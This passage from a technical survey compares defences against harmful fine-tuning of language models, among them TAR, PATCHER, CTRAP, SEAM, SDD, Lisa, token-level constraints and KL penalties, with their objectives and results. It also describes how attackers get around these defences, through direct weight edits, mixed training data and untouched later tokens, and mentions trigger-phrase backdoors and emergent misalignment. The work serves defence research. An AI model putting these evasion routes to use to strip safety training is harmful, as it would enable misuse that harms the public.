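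TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates the attack itself and trains the model so that the attacker ends up with a bad result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents it as protection for published weights. The full method takes many simulated steps. Huang and colleagues reduce it to one, to compare it with Booster:

$$\min_w\; r(w) - \lambda\,h\big(w - \alpha\nabla h(w)\big)$$

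The program takes a harmful step, measures the harmful loss at the weights where the step ends, and updates the original weights to make that loss higher. The retain loss $r(w)$ keeps the model useful. It combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with the distance between the model's internal activations on that text and the starting model's. Because the retain loss uses harmless text, rather than the harmful prompts with refusals used in Booster's alignment loss, TAR doesn't itself teach the model to refuse.

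The attack terms of TAR and Booster look similar, but they can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that a harmful step lowers one model's harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.5 and another's from 1.60 to 1.58. TAR's term favors the first model, because its harmful loss is still higher after the step. Booster's penalty favors the second, because its loss fell by only 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the first. The model that Booster actually produced resembles the second, with a low starting loss that falls slowly.

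For a small step, the same Taylor expansion as before shows how the two are related:

$$-h\big(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\big) \approx -h(w) + \alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert^2$$

The second term on the right penalises large harmful gradients, much as Booster does. The first term, which Booster lacks, pushes the harmful loss up. In the one-parameter bowl $h(w)=w^2$, Booster's penalty pulled the weight from 3 towards the harmful minimum at 0, but TAR's term pushes it outwards. This is because the loss after the simulated step, $0.64w^2$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, grows as the weight moves away from 0.

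That growth is also a risk, and Huang and colleagues blame it for the collapse of the TAR-like objective they tried before settling on Booster's.

But their trial may not have been a fair test of TAR. They describe TAR's harmful term as an entropy loss but used cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss, in the trial. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, whereas cross-entropy has no maximum. They also don't say whether the trial included a retain loss like TAR's, which would have penalised a model for losing the ability to write ordinary text.

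*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. For each subject, a version of Llama-3-8B hardened with TAR went through 26 fine-tuning attacks. Its average accuracy afterwards was between 27.1% and 35.2%, depending on the subject, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Before the attacks, the hardened models scored between 54.7% and 60.7% on MMLU. The hazardous-knowledge accuracies can't be compared with harmful scores, because losing hazardous knowledge is a different kind of safety from refusing to share it.

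A longer simulated attack is more realistic but takes a lot of compute. TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update of the defended model, so doubling the length of the attack roughly doubles the compute needed for simulation.

### Reusing one long attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to afford longer simulations. Its method, PATCHER, runs one long attack, records how far and in what direction the attack moved the weights, and reuses that displacement for many updates. In outline:

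```python
for loop in range(15):
    attacked = fine_tune(copy(w), harmful_data, steps=300)
    delta = attacked - w                  # where the attack led

    for step in range(1000):
        loss = 0.5 * f(w + delta) + 0.5 * f(w)
        w = update(w, loss)               # delta stays fixed
```

Here `f` is the alignment loss. PATCHER uses harmful data only to find the weights an attack would produce, then trains the model to refuse at both those weights and its current ones. Training takes 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps.

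The objective has the same form as VAA's, but uses the displacement from a real training run instead of a single gradient step. This gives it an advantage over both TAR and Booster's penalty. The alignment loss can't fall below zero, so training has no quantity it can inflate without limit. The loss is also lowest when the model refuses after the attack, which is the defender's goal, whereas Booster's penalty can be small for a model that already complies.

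PATCHER takes a shortcut similar to Booster's. It treats the displacement as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change where the attack leads. The resulting error in the gradient, as a fraction of the true gradient's length, is at most about

$$\eta N M_- + \eta\,(N - n)\,G M_+$$

if the real attack has $N$ steps and the simulated one has $n$, with $n$ no larger than $N$. $M_-$ and $M_+$ are limits on the curvature of the harmful loss and the alignment loss, and $G$ limits the ratio between their gradients. Reusing the displacement for $k$ updates adds a term of order $\eta^2 k$, which is small when the learning rate is small.

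The formula supports longer simulations, since its second term vanishes when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack. In the main experiments the attack ran for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so the first term alone exceeds 1 unless $M_-$ is below 50. At an error of 1 or more, the bound no longer ensures that an update helps. The analysis also assumes plain gradient descent and an attacker who uses the defender's harmful data, so it is more useful for explaining the design than for guaranteeing the result.

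The main tests used full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench set that drew an answer rated fully harmful by a judge model. Each figure is an average over five seeds. PATCHER's training used BeaverTails but not the other two collections.

| Source of the attack's harmful data | Plain training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
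|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 57.4 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 68.2 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 77.7 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

PATCHER cut harmful answers by two thirds when the attack data came from the same collection as its own training data, and by about half with PKU-SafeRLHF. With Toxic-DPO the improvement was under five points, less than the standard deviation of 6.2 for plain training. The improvement after the Toxic-DPO attack was clearer on two other sets of test prompts, with harmful answers at 15.7% against 25.2% and 57.3% against 71.1%. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew.

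PATCHER's protection depended heavily on the length of the simulated attack. It gave little protection with 50 steps and improved quickly as the number rose to 300, with smaller gains beyond that. This is some evidence that a one-step simulation like Booster's is too short to prepare a model for full fine-tuning, although the two methods also use different losses.

Reusing the displacement also weakens the protection. After the BeaverTails attack, the AdvBench figure was 8.8% when PATCHER refreshed the displacement every 200 steps, 11.0% at every 500 steps, and 18.2% at the default of every 1,000. With the default, training takes 2.25 times as long as plain training, compared with 3.3 times for Booster and 2.5 times for TAR. A developer with computing power to spare would probably do better to refresh the displacement more often.

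PATCHER disturbs the weights along the path that harmful training takes, while OASIS removes the component of its disturbance that lies along the harmful gradient. Both report large improvements over earlier defences, but on different models and with different measures of harm. Testing both against the same attack, with disturbances of the same size, would show whether the defence works better when the disturbance follows the harmful direction or excludes it.

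## Objectives that make harmful fine-tuning damage the model

The defences described so far try to keep a model refusing harmful requests, or prevent it from learning harmful answers, while an attacker trains it. Another approach lets the harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a model of little use. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) call the second approach self-destruction and the first, which is more usual, anchoring.

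If harmful fine-tuning damages the model, an attacker who has the original weights can always start again with gentler fine-tuning. The defense therefore protects published weights only if every attack strong enough to remove the refusals is also strong enough to ruin the model.

### The original self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for a milder goal, which was to make one harmful task so hard to learn that an attacker would do as well starting from an untrained network. Its method, MLAC, trains the model so that its loss on the harmful task is high after several simulated fine-tuning steps, as TAR later did. A second term in the objective keeps the model good at a task the developer wants to preserve.

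They tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, which was supposed to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender. Even with 50 trials to find good training settings, a simulated attacker predicted gender about as well with a randomly initialised network as with the protected model. MLAC's objective doesn't train the model to lose its other abilities, and Zloczower and colleagues class it as anchoring, alongside TAR. Three methods from 2025 do aim to make harmful fine-tuning damage those abilities.

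### CTRAP: one step from collapse

CTRAP, short for collapse trap, uses the same kind of one-step simulation as Booster but asks for a different result. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, define a collapse loss $c(w)$, which is low when the model predicts one fixed token, such as "error", at every position in an ordinary conversation. In the alignment stage they minimise

$$f(w) + \lambda\, c\big(w - \alpha\nabla h(w)\big)$$

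where $f$ is the alignment loss and $h$ the harmful loss, as before. At each training step, the program

1. computes the harmful gradient and takes a simulated harmful step,
2. measures at the shifted weights how far the model is from repeating "error" on ordinary dialogue, and
3. updates the original weights to reduce that distance, while also training them on refusals and normal helpful answers.

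A first-order expansion shows what the second term rewards:

$$c\big(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\big) \approx c(w) - \alpha\,\nabla h(w)^\top\nabla c(w)$$

The product on the right is large when the harmful gradient and the collapse gradient point the same way. Lowering the harmful loss then also moves the model towards repeating "error". The $c(w)$ term is an unwanted side effect because it pushes the model to collapse immediately. The helpful answers in the alignment data have to counteract this push, and they come from the same conversations CTRAP uses to measure collapse.

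Yi and colleagues, who include Booster's lead author, kept most of Booster's training settings, including LoRA. They attacked each model with up to 500 examples, all harmful, and separately with SST2 film reviews after replacing 5% to 25% of them with harmful data. The table gives harmful scores after the strongest attack of each kind.

| Model | Attack | Plain training | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
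| Gemma2-9B | 500 harmful examples | 65.5 | 66.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25% harmful | 28.4 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 500 harmful examples | 36.7 | 44.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25% harmful | 21.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 500 harmful examples | 52.6 | 68.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 25% harmful | 30.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

CTRAP's advantage over Booster is largest when all the fine-tuning data are harmful, an attack that the Booster paper didn't test. With 500 harmful examples, Booster's models scored between 1.4 and 15.8 points worse than undefended ones. But on Llama2-7B, CTRAP seems to have delayed the damage rather than prevented it. Its score worsened from 2.7 with 300 harmful examples to 12.8 with 400 and 30.7 with 500, the most tested.

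The trap works as intended in the sample answers, where the attacked model writes a few sensible words and then repeats "error". However, the paper's results tables include no test of general ability after an attack, so it's unclear how often a low harmful score reflects collapse rather than refusal. The loss curves don't resolve this, because Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises during harmful training, while by their own formula it should fall as the model collapses. They may have plotted a different quantity.

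Harmless fine-tuning didn't trigger the damage. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 93.7% on SST2 (93.0% after plain training), 84.9% on AG News (85.6%) and 40.7% on GSM8K (40.7%). The largest loss was three points, for Qwen2-7B on GSM8K. All three tasks are narrow, though, and they don't include AlpacaEval, the open-ended task on which Booster had failed. The alignment stage took 2.8 times as long as plain training.

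### SEAM: opposing gradients

SEAM works on the gradients directly. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute a harmful gradient $g_h$ and a second gradient $g_b$ from the loss on ordinary instructions and answers. They then train the model to make the two point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{g_h^\top g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

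It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_h = (2, 1)$ and $g_b = (-1, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is about −0.95. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by $-0.1 \times (2,1) = (-0.2, -0.1)$. To first order, a loss changes by the product of its gradient and the movement:

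- harmful loss: $2 \times (-0.2) + 1 \times (-0.1) = -0.5$
- ordinary loss: $(-1) \times (-0.2) + (-1) \times (-0.1) = +0.3$

The attacker's model gets better at harmful answers and worse at everything else. By the same arithmetic, an honest user is protected, because a step on ordinary data moves the weights by $(0.1, 0.1)$, which lowers the ordinary loss by 0.2 and raises the harmful loss by 0.3.

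With the default weights, the full objective is roughly

$$f(w) - h(w) + \beta\, s(w), \qquad \beta = 0.01$$

where $f$ is the loss on refusals. The middle term pushes the harmful loss up, so an attacker has to train for longer and does more damage on the way. Because that loss has no upper limit, Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to it, which weakens the push as the loss grows.

Minimising $s$ by gradient descent would require second derivatives. SEAM estimates their effect, as Booster does, from the change in a gradient after a small shift in the weights:

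$$\nabla s \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\frac{g_h(w+\epsilon d_h)-g_h(w)}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{g_b(w+\epsilon d_b)-g_b(w)}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\right]$$

Here $d_h$ is the unit vector along $g_b$ with its component along $g_h$ removed, and $d_b$ is the same with $g_b$ and $g_h$ swapped. The method worked with $\epsilon = 0.001$. Much smaller values make the estimate numerically unstable, and larger ones make it inaccurate. The cosine term roughly triples training time.

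Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating on a scale of 0 to 100. Ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score roughly 25%. Before this fine-tuning, ability was 51.6 for the undefended model and 50.8 for SEAM. Each figure below averages 20 runs.

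| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the two highest learning rates, the SEAM model produced strings of disconnected words. At the lower rates, it lost some ability but mostly kept refusing, so much of the protection there must have come from the refusal training and the raised harmful loss. The cosine term is still essential against stronger attacks. With $\beta$ cut to 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ brought harmfulness to 67.5 and left ability at 47.3.

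Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. None of the main attacks on Llama2-7B met both conditions, but some other attacks did. Llama3.2-3B reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with ability at 40.4, and Llama3.1-8B reached 12.6 with ability at 35.5. When the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on, Llama2-7B reached 11.7 with ability at 49.7. These harmfulness scores are low compared with those of the undefended Llama 3 models, which scored above 77 under the same attacks. But they show that an attack can weaken refusals without wrecking the model. SEAM also lowered Llama3.1-8B's ability by 6.3 points before any attack.

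These defenses depend on the attacker using gradient descent on harmful data. An attack that edits the weights directly succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%.

A SEAM model badly damaged by harmful fine-tuning is very hard to repair. Fifty epochs of training on 10,000 examples raised its ability score only from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. But an attacker who has kept the original file doesn't need to repair the damaged model.

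### SDD: fluent answers to the wrong question

SDD (self-degraded defence) changes the training data but not the loss. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) pair each harmful prompt with a good answer to an unrelated, harmless question. A request for help with violence might get instructions for making coffee. They draw the answers at random from public instruction datasets, use a text-similarity model to find and replace any relevant ones, and run 500 steps of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

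The paper argues that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's original answers less likely, so if those answers are fluent and helpful, the attacker will be training the model away from fluent, helpful text in general. The last step is doubtful, because training on a harmful answer makes an original answer about making coffee less likely as a reply to the harmful prompt, but it needn't make the model worse at answering someone who asks how to make coffee. The paper proves that harmful training can reduce general accuracy in a much simplified model under some conditions, but it doesn't prove that SDD creates those conditions.

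Still, the measured effect is large. After harmful fine-tuning, the SDD version of Llama-2-7b-chat scored 29.3% on MMLU, down from 47.0%. After harmless fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, it scored 49.1%. The undefended model's score after the same harmful training is missing. That comparison matters because a harsh enough attack can ruin a model without this kind of defense, as happened to Qwen3-8B in tests by Hossain and colleagues. The undefended Llama 2 in the SEAM experiments lost less than three points of ability, which suggests that SDD caused much of the drop. However, the two attacks weren't the same.

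Chen and colleagues also report the share of answers that received the worst harmfulness grade. For the SDD chat model, it was 0% after attacks with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, compared with 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0% for the undefended model. The 50.0% and 80.3% figures are identical to those Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so they may come from that paper rather than a new run of the attack. SDD did less well on the base version of Llama-2-7b, which has had no safety training. The share there was 15% to 21%, compared with 43% to 57% for the undefended model.

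A drawback of SDD in ordinary use is that the model answers a harmful request with irrelevant text instead of declining. Chen and colleagues offer a variant that puts a refusal before the irrelevant answer, and report that it protects about as well as the original.

### An attacker who mixes in ordinary data

An attacker who wants to keep the model useful can train on ordinary examples alongside the harmful ones. In the two-weight example, suppose the attacker follows $g_h + m\,g_b$, where $m$ is the relative weight of the ordinary data. To first order, both losses fall whenever

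$$|s|\,\frac{\lVert g_h\rVert}{\lVert g_b\rVert} \;<\; m \;<\; \frac{1}{|s|}\,\frac{\lVert g_h\rVert}{\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

With the vectors above, this range is narrow, from 1.5 to 1.67. It disappears only when the gradients are exactly opposite. At a cosine of −0.5, the upper limit is four times the lower one. Opposing gradients therefore make a mixed attack harder to balance but don't rule it out. The gradients will also change as training updates the weights.

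Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against mixtures of Alpaca and harmful data. With 20% harmful data, the undefended model reached a harmfulness of 76.6, while the SEAM model reached 9.5, just below their threshold of 10. They describe SEAM's loss of ability as scaling with the harmful share, but their figures show hardly any loss, with ability at 50.9 before the attack and 50.8 after it. The ordinary data kept the model useful, as the calculation suggests, and the model still resisted learning harm.

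In another test, the attacker's objective also included the loss on Alpaca, with a weight $m$ of up to 0.2. SEAM's harmfulness reached 9.4, with ability at 44.6. Three of the five harmfulness scores exactly match those in the mixing test, although the undefended scores differ, so one set may be a copying error. A mixture with 20% harmful data corresponds to $m = 4$ if all examples count equally, so neither test covered weights between 0.2 and 4.

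The mixed attacks on CTRAP are a weaker test of this idea, because training on one-word film-review labels would do little to preserve a model's ability to hold a conversation. Chen and colleagues report no mixed attack on SDD. Zloczower and colleagues later attacked both CTRAP and SDD for longer, but used only harmful data.

### A user whose data look harmful

A hospital might fine-tune a model on questions about overdoses, or a security firm on descriptions of malware. If the gradients from such data resemble those from harmful data, the objective could cause legitimate fine-tuning to destroy the customer's model.

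Of the three papers, only the one on SEAM examines anything like this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with suitable answers. Its ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and it refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, while still refusing 98% of unsafe ones. This is encouraging, but they used LoRA, which barely triggers the trap even when the data are harmful (their two standard LoRA attacks left ability at about 48). Full fine-tuning on the same prompts would be a much better test.

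A fine-tuning service also has to consider customers who upload some harmful examples by accident. SEAM's mixing results are encouraging here, since the model kept its ability with up to 20% harmful data. For CTRAP, Yi and colleagues report harmful scores for mixed uploads but not accuracy on the film reviews, so a provider can't tell from these results whether such a customer would get back a working classifier or one that answers "error".

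## Constraints applied while the user's data are being trained on

In addition to safeguards at the alignment stage, a fine-tuning service can change the loss of the customer's training job. By then it has the customer's actual data, whereas Booster has to prepare for a simulated attack. In the formulas below, $g(w)$ is the loss on the user's data, and $f$ and $h$ are still the alignment loss and the harmful loss.

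### Lisa: alternating between refusals and the user's task

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier defence from Booster's team, starts from plain alternation between $K_1$ training steps on alignment data and $K_2$ steps on the user's data. This roughly minimises $f(w) + g(w)$.

Alternation alone did little. On SST2 with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 51.6 with no alignment steps, 48.4 when a tenth of the steps used alignment data, and 46.0 when half did. Huang and colleagues noticed that the weights moved a long way between switches, and suspected that each stretch of training was undoing the previous one. Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, a penalty on moving far from where the last stretch ended:

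$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; g(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

At the minimum in the second line the gradient is zero, which gives

$$w_{t+1} - \tilde w_{t+1} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla g(w_{t+1})$$

For a given gradient, a larger $\rho$ keeps the weights closer to those that the refusal training produced. In practice the program doesn't solve either problem exactly, and by default takes 100 steps on alignment data and 900 on the user's, with $\rho = 1$. The paper proves that the procedure converges if $\rho$ is large enough, but not that the resulting model refuses harmful requests.

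The table shows the two components separately. Each figure is the average of five runs on SST2 with Llama2-7B, each using 5,000 examples, of which between 0 and 30% are harmful.

| Training method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation only | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Proximal term only | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Lisa (both) | 39.58 | 94.75 |

The proximal term provides most of the protection. Without alignment steps, its reference point stays fixed, so it pulls the model back to its starting weights throughout fine-tuning. That keeps the model safe but stops it from learning the task. On GSM8K, the proximal term alone left accuracy at 4.2%, no better than the 4.3% of a model trained only on alignment data. With alternation, the reference point moves at every switch, and the model can learn the task, though it becomes somewhat less safe.

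All these harmful scores are high because the models weren't very safe to begin with. Training only on alignment data still gave a score of 33.8. Under the default attack, plain training scored 51.6 and Lisa scored 40.2, so Lisa prevented nearly two thirds of the increase above 33.8.

With Llama2-7B, Lisa reduced accuracy more on GSM8K than it had on sentiment classification, which is an easier task. GSM8K accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%, while the harmful score fell from 52.3 to 36.8. With Mistral-7B, however, GSM8K accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

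### Booster followed by Lisa

A provider can harden its model once with Booster and then use Lisa for each customer's fine-tuning job. The Booster paper tested this combination on GSM8K. The figures below are for Llama2-7B, averaged over fine-tuning sets with 5% to 20% harmful data.

| Defence | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.60 | 15.55 |
| Lisa | 10.38 | 12.00 |
| Booster | 11.48 | 18.05 |
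| Booster+Lisa | 1.88 | 13.83 |

The combination did far better than either defence alone, and it didn't weaken as uploads grew. With 2,000 examples, its harmful score was 2.0, compared with 38.5 for Booster.

Adding Lisa to Booster makes the customer's model less accurate. Out of 1,000 maths problems, the Booster model would solve about 181 and the Booster+Lisa model about 138, nearly a quarter fewer. The loss is smaller compared with a model with no defence, which would solve about 156. Booster+Lisa needed 2,000 training examples to reach the 16.1% accuracy that plain training reached with 1,000. A customer with plenty of data may not mind needing more examples, but one who collected them all by hand probably will.

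This drawback may be specific to weaker models. With Gemma2-9B, the combination reached 61.1%, higher than Booster (58.4%) or plain training (59.5%). With Qwen2-7B, it reached 69.1%, compared with 70.0% for Booster and 66.8% for plain training. The combination's harmful scores were 1.1 with Gemma2-9B and 1.7 with Qwen2-7B.

The small-step calculation for Booster suggests why Booster and Lisa complement each other. How much a short move in the weights can lower the harmful loss is limited by the size of the harmful gradient, which Booster reduces, and by the length of the move, which Lisa reduces. Lisa also keeps the weights closer to the region where Booster trained the harmful loss to be flat. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring the gradient and the length of the move.

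Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Antibody* using three separate datasets, after finding that the defender's examples, the attacker's examples and the test prompts overlapped in the harmful datasets used in earlier work, including Booster's. The earlier result held. With a 20% harmful share, averaged over three seeds, Booster+Lisa had a harmful score of 1.29 and 12.23% accuracy on GSM8K, while Booster had a harmful score of 9.06 and 16.27% accuracy.

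Neither paper tried the combination on AlpacaEval, where Booster had failed and Lisa had worked.

### Protecting the first few tokens

Lisa restrains all the weights equally. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) starts from the observation that refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four gradient steps and 87.9% after six. The gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were both largest at the first few tokens of the answers.

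The defence is a loss that lets each token's probability rise only so far above its original value. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the current model gives token $t$ of the user's answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The new loss for one example is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t \log r_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Differentiating gives the ordinary gradient for each token, multiplied by

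$$\frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, $r_t = 1$ and the multiplier is 1. If training then makes a token ten times as likely, the multiplier with $\beta_t = 2$ falls to $2/101$, or about 0.02, and learning at that position nearly stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.89. The method sets $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

Unlike Booster, this needs no simulated step, so it fits into an ordinary loss function:

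```python
# Log-probabilities of the user's answer tokens, one row per answer
ratio = logp_now - logp_original          # log r_t

beta = torch.full_like(ratio, 0.1)
beta[:, 0] = 0.5
beta[:, 1:5] = 2.0

per_token = -(2 / beta) * F.logsigmoid(beta * ratio)
loss = (per_token * answer_mask).sum() / answer_mask.sum()
```

The original model never changes, so the program can compute `logp_original` once for the whole dataset.

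The results depend heavily on $\beta$. The next table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew harmful answers after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and the accuracy on GSM8K after separate, harmless fine-tuning on that dataset. Before any fine-tuning, these figures were 1.5% and 25.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Constraint | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
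| $\beta = 0.1$ on every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ on every token | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| $\beta = 2$ on every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

The strictest setting produced the safest model but made it fail at the customer's task, with maths accuracy falling to 2.1%, far below its starting level. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens kept about three quarters of the improvement in maths. The loss was under two points on dialogue summaries and database queries, and Gemma-1.1-7B lost nothing on GSM8K.

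The constraint also cut the rate of harmful answers from 79.5% to 8.1% after training on the kind of non-toxic examples that every moderation tool had missed in 2023. For a model trained to misbehave only when given a trigger phrase, the rate fell from 90.9% to 10.9%.

Part of the protection comes from warming up the learning rate. The multiplier is 1 at the start, so the first few steps are effectively unconstrained, and an attack needs only a few steps to succeed. In the experiments, the learning rate therefore rises gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, harmful answers under the constrained loss reached 29.1% in the main attack and 69.6% with the non-toxic examples.

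On harmless data, warm-up accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4%. Adding only warm-up lowered it to 3.8%, and adding the constraint as well lowered it to 3.2%. A provider worried mainly about honest customers might get most of the benefit from a gentler learning-rate schedule, at no extra cost.

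The method barely constrains tokens after the fifth, and the paper acknowledges that attacks designed to exploit this may get around it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect by identity rather than position. It compares the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version give each token on harmful questions, and picks the 50 tokens with the largest differences.

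### KL penalties and emergent misalignment

A provider can also hold the model's whole set of predictions near the original's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The training loss becomes

$$g(w) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w, w_0)$$

where $w_0$ stands for the original weights and the program computes the divergence on the user's own examples. With LoRA this is cheap in memory, since switching off the adapter recovers the original model for the extra forward pass.

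The most careful comparison of such penalties concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general. In one well-known case, models trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets, one of flawed code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini then graded each model's answers to open-ended questions from outside those fields.

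They wanted a defence that stops the broad misbehaviour without hindering other learning. To test whether a defence hinders other learning, they built OpSwap, a set of algebra problems in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The task is harmless, but a model can only learn it by moving far from its old predictions.

They compared the KL penalty with several alternatives. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. Another, interleaving, mixes ordinary instruction data into the user's dataset, which amounts to adding a second loss. The first three columns below are averages over the four datasets, and the last is the average over the three OpSwap levels with altered symbols.

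| Method | Broadly misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Bad answers in the trained field | OpSwap accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty prevented misalignment and kept answers coherent, but it also kept the model from learning OpSwap. The penalised model scored the same as the untrained model at all three levels.

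A rough calculation makes this failure surprising. Suppose the original model gives the new correct token almost no probability. If the penalty measures the divergence from the original model's predictions to the new ones, giving that token probability $p$ costs about

$$-\log p - \lambda\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With the $\lambda$ of 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues used, that is 91%. Measuring the divergence in the other direction also leaves the token likely, unless its original probability was extremely small. So the best compromise would still answer correctly. Either training stopped well short of it, or the penalty was stronger in effect than 0.1 suggests, for instance because the code summed it over tokens but averaged the prediction loss.

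The KL penalty did better on other unfamiliar tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. In a reinforcement-learning job on GSM8K, it was 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without. The "evil" direction did much worse on GSM8K. Accuracy stayed at its initial 66.0% at the weaker setting and fell to 38.3% at the stronger one.

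Interleaving selected data gave the best results overall. The selection compares an aligned model with several that the researchers had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. For each candidate example $d$, with average loss $L$ per token, the score is

$$s(d) = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

An answer scores high if it is likely under the aligned model but not under the misaligned ones. The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops very easy examples from dominating the ranking. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals. Including them made the model give incoherent answers to general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. Lisa, by contrast, uses refusals as its extra data. Adding 5% of selected data was enough.

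Interleaving left the narrow behaviour intact, which Kaczér and colleagues count as a success because it shows that the method doesn't interfere with what the customer is teaching. But the model trained on bad medical advice still gave bad advice on about half of the medical questions. A provider using this method would stop the damage from spreading but still serve a dangerous medical assistant. Each of these misalignment figures comes from a single run, so the small gaps between the best methods don't mean much.

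### AsFT: restricting the direction of the update

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, penalise movement in some directions and not others. They subtract the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version, and call the difference $d$ the alignment direction. In their tests, Llama-2-7B stayed safe over long moves along $d$ but quickly became unsafe when it moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. So they split each update $\Delta W$ into a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it, and penalise the second part:

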